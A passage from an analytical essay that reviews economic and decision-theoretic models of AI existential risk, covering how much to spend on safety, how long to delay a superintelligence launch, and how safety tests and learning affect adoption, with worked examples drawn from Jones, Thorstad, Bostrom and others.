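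These are thresholds for adopting AI now rather than never, so they don't show that adopting it now is better than waiting. For example, the risk might be 20% today but 10% in twenty years. In Jones's case with 10% growth, longer lives and γ at 2, never adopting AI would then score 325 in the model's units, adopting it today would score 366, and waiting twenty years would score 380. Adopting AI today would be a mistake, even though today's risk is well below the threshold of 29%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and says that calculations like his apply from that point.

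He also notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse and would set lower thresholds.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones's planner can only accept the risk or refuse it. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* compares several futures after AI systems take over the world's main decisions, and its planner can also pay to reduce the risk. They expect successful AI to raise economic growth towards the growth rate of computing hardware, historically 20–30% a year. But with realistic risk aversion, the planner would still pay a lot to prevent extinction, and might give up transformative AI if some risk remained. If utility has no upper limit, the planner accepts the gamble more readily but would still pay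 a remarkable amount to reduce the risk. So although logarithmic utility can justify extreme gambles, it is not an argument against safety work.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much a selfish population, one that puts no weight on future generations, should pay to reduce its existential risk. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

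In his baseline, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a total of one year's GDP would eliminate half of the reducible part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different parameter values, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year, though it is zero in about a third of them. Giving weight to as many future people as are alive today raises the best level in the baseline to 29.5%.

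These percentages, from a draft of March 2025, seem too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now, that reduction is worth less than $19,000 a person. His equation appears to compare the whole benefit of ten years of spending with only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years were counted, the best baseline spending would be zero. Spending can still be worthwhile on selfish grounds if the danger is greater. At a 10% risk of extinction, which is within the range of median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the same $85,000 would bring a benefit of about $188,000.

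### When high risk makes safety less valuable

It seems natural that the more dangerous the world is, the more it matters to make this century safer. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the opposite is often true. He begins with a model in which each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand.

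If people reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. This century and the expected future after it are together worth v/r if people survive, so the gain is f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because it raises the chance of survival by ten times as much, but the expected future is a tenth as long.

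A reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, so it is worth less in a more dangerous world. At a risk of 20% per century, it is worth five years, whereas Bostrom's figure was 10 million years. Both calculations add up value without discounting, and the whole difference comes from how long the future is likely to last.

Thorstad then makes later centuries more valuable in the model, to see whether this restores the very large value that many philosophers give to preventing extinction. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. If the value of a century rises with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5 present centuries at 20% risk and about 50,000 at 0.2%. If every century has the same value and the risk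 is 20%, even lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. If humanity is living through a time of perils, surviving this century could open up a long and safe future. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, with a 20% risk per century until the dangerous period ends:

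| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The reply therefore works if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, and making one of those centuries safer hardly helps. Thorstad compares humanity to a person who has a 20% chance of dying every day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, it makes more sense to enjoy the days that remain.

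The value of going slowly also depends on how much risk remains after maturity. If the ten-step model's mature civilisation faces a 20% risk per century, it can expect to last about four more centuries, and the slow policy's advantage of 3.9 percentage points is worth about 16 years of mature civilisation. At 0.01% per century, the same advantage is worth about 39,000 years. At the higher risk, ordinary benefits to people alive during the next few generations could easily determine which speed is better.

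Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall as far and as soon as the reply requires. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen or how much it would help. Greater international unity, for instance, would lead governments to consider everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. A country with 5% of the world's population would then consider at most 20 times as many people, but the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

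He defers the argument that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Binder's model of AI deployment similarly assumes that a successful deployment ends the danger. Anyone who uses such a model to justify a long delay for safety, or rushing despite the danger, relies on that assumption for most of the value at stake.

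## How long to delay one dangerous technology

Suppose that one technology, such as superintelligent AI, would end the dangerous period if its launch went well and cause an existential catastrophe if it went badly. Choosing between speed and caution then means choosing a launch date. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers more time to lower the transition risk of the launch, but it also adds a year of background risk. (Calculations without a source are again illustrations.)

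### The date with the best chance of survival

Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, s the safety progress rate and h the background risk per year. After a wait of t years, the launch risk is p = p₀ × e^(−st). Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, so its chance of survival is:

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀ × e^(−st))

One more year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about s × p. It also brings a chance h of a background catastrophe, but this only makes a difference if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − p. Waiting therefore pays as long as s × p is greater than h × (1 − p). The best date comes when the two are equal, and setting the derivative of S(t) to zero gives the same answer:

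p* = h / (h + s)

t* = (1/s) × ln(p₀ / p*)

If the launch risk is already at or below p*, the best date is today.

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, p* is 0.001 / 0.101, or just under 1%. If launching today carries a risk of 20%, the risk takes 10 × ln(20.2), or about 30 years, to fall to p*. The chance of survival is then 96.1%, compared with 80% for launching today. Waiting just ten years achieves most of this gain, raising the chance to 91.7%. Launching at any time between 20 and 45 years from now gives a chance of survival within one percentage point of the maximum.

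The answer is much more sensitive to the background risk:

| Background risk per year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84.0% |
| 2.5% | 20% | None | 80.0% |

The wait also has an upper limit, however fast safety work goes. Launching today gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting t years gives at most e^(−ht), where h is the annual background risk, even if the launch ends up perfectly safe. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting more than 223 years is therefore worse than launching today.

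The rule compares one year with the next, so it can miss a later gain. Suppose the launch risk will stay at 20% for ten years, until a breakthrough lowers it to 5%. Waiting one more year brings no benefit, so under the rule we would launch today, with an 80% chance of survival, whereas waiting for the breakthrough would give us a 94% chance.

### Three earlier models of the same choice

Binder derived this rule in 2021, using the same 0.1% and 10% as an example. He was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. If safety progress is only 3% a year, for instance, the acceptable risk rises from 1% to 3.2%.

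Binder also pointed out that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk. Suppose a government faces a background risk of 1% a year to its own survival and so accepts a launch risk of up to 9.1%. Its system carries a risk of 15%, so it waits. If somebody publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 8%, the government launches at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was about 1%. But publication does harm only if a more careful developer would otherwise have launched first. Without such a developer, the government would have launched about five years later anyway, at a risk of 9.1%.

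GiveWell's 2015 blog post *Differential technological development* calculates how much AI's own risk would have to rise to cancel the benefit of getting advanced AI sooner. In the 2008 conference survey, the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. GiveWell spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safe AI would make these other risks negligible.

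Getting AI a year sooner then lowers total risk unless it raises AI risk by more than 3.3% of its original level. For ten years sooner, the threshold is 33%. In GiveWell's example, 20 extra years of research would halve AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%. That would cut the risk by an average of 0.125 percentage points a year, less than the break-even rate of 0.16, so faster AI would make humanity safer.

This example is close to break-even, and a small change reverses the result. If the risk halves along an exponential path, safety progress is about 3.5% a year and the first year of research removes 0.17 percentage points of risk. The best delay under the launch rule is then about three years. The ratio of AI risk to all other risk matters more. If AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, speeding it up by one year does harm if this raises AI risk by more than 0.12% of its original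 level. Brian Tomasik, a commenter on the post, estimated that the ratio was close to ten and concluded that the model implies AI should not be sped up.

GiveWell also doubted that other risks would be spread evenly over time. For example, if advanced AI would arrive in 2050 anyway and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, getting AI sooner doesn't reduce the risk from nanotechnology.

McAleese started from a much higher launch risk in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research, which aims to give AI systems beneficial goals, would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he put the total state risk from nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and similar dangers at 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's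 delay for research removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese thought humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

He considered other new technologies a much stronger reason to hurry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers come to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that 8% adds less than 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, far below the one point that research removes each year. On these figures, the best delay is the full 50 years that research needs to bring the launch risk to zero, and the chance of survival is about 96%. But the danger might come all at once, when somebody invents a particular technology. Launching AI before then could help, though McAleese notes that this would leave less time for alignment research.

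The results also depend on his assumption that research reduces the risk by the same amount each year. If research instead removed 2% of the remaining risk each year, the first year would still reduce the risk by one percentage point, but later years would reduce it by less. With other risks at 0.09% a year, the best delay would then be about 123 years, and the chance of survival would be only 86%.

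### Counting the years of people alive today

In these three models, only the survival of humanity counts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the expected remaining life-years of people now alive. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, because it leaves out people who may or may not be born. The main harm of delay is then that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence could develop treatments for disease and aging. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

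He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

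(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold depends heavily on the medical assumption. If a successful launch extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom also allows for improvements in quality of life. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold for those 60 years would rise to 67%.

Like Jones's thresholds for adopting AI, the 97% doesn't show that launching now is better than launching later. For that, Bostrom adds safety progress. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Expected life-years are:

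E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−st)) / m₁

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

Take the same 20% launch risk and 10% safety progress as before. If everyone waits a year, a person gains one more year of present life. The launch risk also falls by about 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 1,400 = 28 years. But the person has a 2.5% chance of dying during the wait and missing an 80% chance of 1,400 years, which costs 0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400 = 28 years. The gain of 29 is only just greater than the loss of 28. In general, the two balance when:

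1 + s × p / m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁

Solving for p gives the launch rule:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here p* is 0.0243 / 0.125, or 19.4%. The launch risk falls from 20% to 19.4% in about three and a half months. Bostrom's figure for this case is 8.1 months because he defines 10% progress as a fall of exactly 10% over a year, slightly faster than a continuous rate of 10%.

Changing what counts has shortened the wait from 30 years to a few months. If m₁ were zero, the new rule would be m₀ / (m₀ + s), which is the survival rule with individual mortality in place of background risk, and mortality is 25 times as high. Each date also does badly by the other standard:

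| Launch date | Humanity survives | Expected life-years per person now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Three and a half months from now | 80.5% | 1,120 |
| 30 years from now | 96.1% | 675 |

A constant death rate of 2.5% overstates the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of a population of roughly 8.2 billion. The current rate is below 2.5% because most people alive today are far from old age and will die decades from now. With m₀ at 0.76%, the same formula gives a launch threshold of 6.4% and a wait of about 11 years. The best wait for people alive today would be somewhat shorter, since their death rate will rise as they age, but it would still be years rather than months.

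### Why fast and slow progress both favor an early launch

The table gives some of the best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for different launch risks today:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
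| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

When safety work is very slow, waiting gains little and people keep dying, so even a high risk is worth taking. As s approaches zero, p* rises to 97%, the threshold for launching now instead of never. When safety work is very fast, p* is low, but the launch risk soon falls to it, so the wait is short. The wait is longest at speeds in between. For a starting launch risk of 80%, it peaks at about 20 years, when the risk falls by around 2.5% a year.

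A short wait can therefore mean either that the launch has become safe or that there is little hope of making it safe. If the risk is 80% today and falls by 90% a year, the launch comes after 1.9 years, at a risk of about 1%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the launch comes after 14.3 years, at a risk of about 69%.

The published table also contains an error. For a risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4, as a commenter on the forum version pointed out.

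### Discounting, better lives and curvature

Bostrom then changes how the model values life-years. This table shows how the best wait responds in three cases from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| How the model values life-years | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
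| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch ten times as good | Launch now | 4.1 years | 2.6 months |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, curvature of 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting favors delay in this model because the years before the launch count too, whereas it favored speed in the ten-step model because the only reward came at the end. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, while one of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces what people could gain from the launch far more than what they could lose. With no safety progress, the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching is worthwhile falls from 97% to 44%.

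Better lives after the launch reverse the effect, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. If life after the launch is so good that the years before it hardly matter, and ρ is the discount rate, the rule becomes:

p* = (m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + s)

Discounting now raises the acceptable launch risk, p*, but p* has a limit even if success would be infinitely good. With a 3% discount rate and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, that limit is 34%. Above 34%, waiting is better because safety work improves the odds of success faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

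Utility curvature here applies to life-years, so an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects to live a thousand years. Bostrom mainly uses a curvature of 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life. Doubling a person's life multiplies its value by 2^0.74, or 1.67. Someone with these preferences would risk immediate death for a doubled life only if the chance of success was above 60%. This leads to longer waits, but if today's risk is at least 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best plan still accepts a launch risk of 21–22%.

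These results also depend on the curvature being well below 1. At 1 or above, Bostrom's formula would make immediate death infinitely bad, so no benefit could justify even a tiny risk of dying today.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. By the simple rule, someone with ten years left should accept a launch risk of up to 50%, while someone with 60 years left should accept at most 14%. In the example with a 20% risk, the person with 60 years left would want to wait nearly four years. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore mean launching sooner.

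### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety work may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom's multiphase model separates the time until AGI exists from any deliberate pause between then and full deployment. He expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work, followed by slower progress as the easy problems run out.

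In one version, the launch risk falls by 5% a year until AGI exists. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for one year and 5% for five years, and by 2% a year after that. The risk in the column headings is what it would be if a launch were possible today, and the waits count from the arrival of AGI:

| AGI exists in | 5% risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
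| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because safety progress slows at those points. The first 3.6 months remove 30% of the risk, and the next year removes a quarter of what is left. After that, a year of waiting removes only 5%, which is often too little to make up for the deaths during that year.

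Bostrom also lets the decision-maker bring AGI forward. If AGI is ten years away and today's risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Waiting before AGI is built is worse than pausing afterward, because safety work is slower before then and people die at the same rate. His slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from this model.

The same plan gives humanity a slightly lower chance of survival than the best plan without acceleration. It launches nine years earlier, but at a risk of 10.5% instead of 8.3%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of survival falls from 90.7% to 89.4%. The case for hurrying toward AGI therefore depends on how Bostrom counts deaths as well as on the burst of safety progress.

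The benefit of a late pause also depends on the finished system being fairly safe to keep and study. In Gan's model of an AI lab, advanced systems are dangerous to operate even before full deployment, so a late pause can raise the total risk. Bostrom considers a similar case in which the arrival of AGI doubles everyone's death rate, perhaps through new weapons or war. For a 20% risk with AGI available now, this would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medicine instead cut the annual death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause for an 80% risk would grow from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

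In further work on the model, he adds safety tests and replaces the fixed date with a policy that depends on their results. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Leaving out future people

Many commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that it gives no value to future generations. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live eons from now. The commenter answered that caring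 less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

Even a modest concern for later generations makes the wait much longer. Another commenter recalculated the waits for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, by which time the risk would be about 6%. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

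Another way to include the future is to add a value for humanity's survival to the life-years. With a background risk of 0.1% and continuous safety progress of 10%, the best wait rises from three and a half months to about six and a half years if each person values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life, and to about 22 years if they value it ten times as much. The very short waits therefore apply to people who place almost no value on what happens to humanity after them.

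### A certain loss and a shared risk

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that, at the 97% threshold, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would therefore score the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would consider the first option monstrous, but the second is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

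Bostrom replied that the 97% is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, not what is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected outcomes are the same. Some people would also object to a result in which a few live for centuries and the rest die.

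These are reasons to reject the certain deal, but they don't make the gamble more attractive. Like Jones's planner, the later models count the loss of everyone as no worse than the sum of individual deaths, which is the feature the commenter criticised.

### Whether the wait renews itself

Suppose the best delay under the model is three years. A commenter argued that if someone reran the model a year later for the people alive then, the best delay would again be three years, so the launch would never happen.

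The objection fails in the simple model because the launch threshold stays the same while the risk keeps falling, so after one year the remaining wait is two years. But it holds in the version with curvature. For a launch risk of 50% that falls by only 0.1% a year, the optimal wait in that version is 1.9 years. This barely improves safety, since the risk is still 49.9% at the end. The purpose of the wait is to give people a little more life before the gamble, because the first years of life count for most. If the calculation is then repeated counting only the years still to come, the optimal wait is again about 1.9 years. To avoid this, the decision-maker has to keep to the original date or count the years that people have lived since the first calculation.

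Bostrom describes two other ways for a delay to go on forever. People may care so much more about immediate dangers than later ones that they postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Or the decision-makers may always be young and healthy enough to gain from waiting, because a new group takes over before the old one runs out of time. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single actor or an international body controlled the launch date.

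### What people actually want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) objects that the model doesn't use people's real preferences. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Many people also care about what happens after their deaths. He thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

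Bostrom expects people's concern for their families to have little overall effect. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. In response to a similar objection on the forum, he said an analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. He also accepted that a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has left for future work.

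Evidence about people's preferences is mixed. One commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which respondents did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Neither shows that people want to take a large risk for a longer life. Another commenter doubted that most people want extreme longevity. In the simple model, if longer lives have no value, m₁ effectively equals m₀ and the acceptable risk is zero. If the launch doubles the quality of life without lengthening it, nobody discounts the future, and safety progress is 10% a year, the acceptable risk is 10%. A launch risk of 20% would then justify waiting about seven years.

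Some commenters suggested that people might gain longer lives without superintelligence, through medical research or through cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but he considered the social obstacles to cryonics formidable and noted that longevity medicine has advanced slowly. He also assumes that everyone shares in the gains from a successful launch and that the worst result of a failed one is death. One commenter pointed out that long lives might go only to the rich, and another that powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in servitude. Both possibilities lower the expected value of a launch for most people now alive, and therefore the risk worth accepting.

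## Policies that respond to new evidence

Under the launch rules in the previous section, people choose a date based on what they know today. The go-fast and safe-and-slow policies are just as rigid, because they set the time for every step before the first one begins. A civilisation that must keep to such a plan waits equally long whether the technology is safe or deadly, and it launches on schedule even if everything it has learned since suggests that launching will be disastrous.

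Option value is the worth of being able to stop after learning more. You can measure it by comparing the best plan that reacts to news with the best plan that ignores it. If no possible news would change the decision, the option value is zero. (Calculations without a source are again illustrations.)

How much we can learn about a 20% risk depends on where the risk comes from. It could mean that one in five technologies of this kind has a hidden flaw that is certain to kill everyone, or that each launch has a 20% chance of doing so at random. Tests can predict the outcome only in the first case, by finding the flaw. The difference doesn't affect a plan with a fixed date, which depends only on the average risk.

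### A test before deployment

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw. A test detects a fatal flaw three quarters of the time and raises no false alarms, but the time it takes adds a 2% background risk of extinction. A future with the technology is worth 1, a future without it is worth v, and extinction is worth 0.

Immediate deployment scores 0.8. If the civilisation tests first, it has a 98% chance of surviving the wait. The technology is then safe with probability 80%, fatal and detected with probability 15%, and fatal but missed with probability 5%. The score is:

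0.98 × (0.80 + 0.15v) = 0.784 + 0.147v

Testing first is better when v exceeds 0.016 / 0.147, or about 0.11. If v is 0.5, testing scores about 0.86. If v is above about 0.92, giving up the technology without testing it is best.

A developer who runs the test but deploys regardless of the result scores 0.784, which is worse than not testing. The whole benefit of testing comes from the 0.147v that the civilisation gains by stopping after an alarm.

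| Test and response | Testing beats immediate deployment if v exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original test, always heeded | 0.11 |
| Detects half of fatal cases | 0.16 |
| Detects a quarter of fatal cases | 0.33 |
| Original test, but the developer ignores half of the alarms | 0.22 |
| Original test, but 5% of safe technologies also set off an alarm | 0.30 |
| Original test, but the developer ignores every alarm | Never better |

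Even a few false alarms matter a lot here, because each one makes the civilisation give up a safe technology, and safe technologies are four times as common as fatal ones.

An alarm need not end the project permanently. If developers can repair the flaw and try again, v is the value of a later launch and may be close to 1, which makes testing much more attractive.

### Bostrom's safety tests

Bostrom adds repeated tests of this kind to his multiphase timing model, in which safety work progresses fastest just after AGI arrives. The initial risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decision-maker considers all seven equally likely. Once AGI exists, researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk to 80% of its level at the last test. A system with current risk r fails a test with probability r.

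If AGI is available now, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the decision-maker's estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. One pass is weak evidence because a system with a 40% risk passes more often than it fails. Bostrom says the tests can separate terrible systems from the rest but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

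A program then works backward from a distant end date to find whether it is better to launch or wait for every combination of date and beliefs. The score is again the life-years of people alive today, with discounting and utility curvature. In one version with AGI available now, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years if the initial risk is really 1%, 2.7 years if it is 20%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%.

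The table compares the best fixed pause with the best policy that uses tests, in six of Bostrom's eight scenarios. "Steady progress" is the yearly fall in risk before AGI and in the five-year stage after the early burst of safety work.

| AGI exists in | Steady progress | Average wait, without and with tests | Risk at launch, without and with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
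| 0 years | 5% | 3.9 and 5.1 years | 22.9% and 20.6% | 3.6% |
| 0 years | 10% | 6.3 and 4.2 years | 15.4% and 16.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.5 and 3.0 years | 15.1% and 11.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.3 and 2.1 years | 15.7% and 14.8% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 5% | 1.3 and 0.9 years | 9.4% and 9.6% | 0.3% |
| 20 years | 10% | 0.3 and 0.3 years | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0.1% |

The appendix describes the seven risk levels as the risk when AGI arrives. But the published averages fit only if the levels are the risk of launching AGI today, and work done before AGI arrives then lowers that risk. When AGI is 20 years away, the tests matter little because this work has removed most of the risk before the first test.

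In the second row, tests bring the launch forward by two years and raise the average risk by 1.5 percentage points. Bostrom's score still improves, because fewer people die waiting for a system that has passed its tests. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would call this a loss, because at a background risk of 0.1% a year, launching two years sooner avoids only about 0.2 points of risk. That person should use the same test results but require more passes before launching.

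Bostrom attributes the small gains in utility partly to the tests being rare and insensitive. Real tests could also show researchers what to fix, which his model leaves out. But he says the value of tests depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### Learning by waiting

In some models, people learn about a danger just by letting time pass. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage that grows with the technology's capabilities, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

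Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would then arrive. The rate doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster is therefore good news, and μ falls according to:

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

If μ starts at 20% and λ is 10% a year, μ falls to 8.4% after ten quiet years and 3.3% after twenty.

The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption typically speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely. This policy differs from both policies in the ten-step model because adoption becomes fast only if the evidence stays favorable.

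Faster improvement in the new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Damage also grows faster, and a short delay gives up relatively little because so much of the benefit lies in the future. Suppose the new technology is 25% more productive than the old one, which doesn't improve. The discount rate is 5%, μ is 20%, λ is 10%, and a sector has an even chance of being unable to switch back. If the new technology improves by 2% a year, adoption is justified under the formula wherever the damage would exceed the sector's output by less than 12%. If it improves by 4% a year, that limit is 4%.

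This comparison holds the new technology's lead over the old one fixed. Faster improvement also widens that lead, which favors adoption and can outweigh the case for caution for a while. The published claims are slightly weaker than the original ones. In the abstract of their 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman called the best path "gradual and convex", meaning it accelerates. The 2024 abstract has "typically convex" and limits the result about faster growth to cases where the damages are large.

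Private firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector can correct this, but a uniform rule generally can't, though banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough still helps.

The model suits disinformation or mass unemployment better than extinction. In it, gradual adoption limits the damage because only the sectors that use the technology suffer. If a system could kill everyone from a single sector, trying it first in the safest one would protect nobody. There would still be a case for waiting, provided that the danger would become clear over time even if nobody used the technology.

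### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions that proviso. (Joshua Gans is not the Li Gan who modelled a frontier AI lab.) In his two-period model, people can discover that a technology is harmful only by using it. If a fraction x of the economy adopts it in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm is x.

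Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology also does damage of 3, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period. In the last column, waiting one period reveals a harmful technology half the time, whatever the level of adoption.

| Chance of harm | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
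|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Full | Full | Full |
| 30% | Full | 59% | None yet |
| 45% | Full | None, ever | None yet |

With a 45% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.35 on average in the first period. But it reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, and the planner keeps it only if it isn't. The option to keep a harmless technology is worth 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.50, which exceeds the first-period loss, so the planner should try it. If the planner can't reverse adoption, the same experiment is too harmful on average to be worthwhile. And if waiting is informative, the planner waits one period, then adopts unless there is bad news.

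With b for the benefit, d for the damage and δ for the weight on the second period, reversible adoption pays when the chance of harm is below:

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

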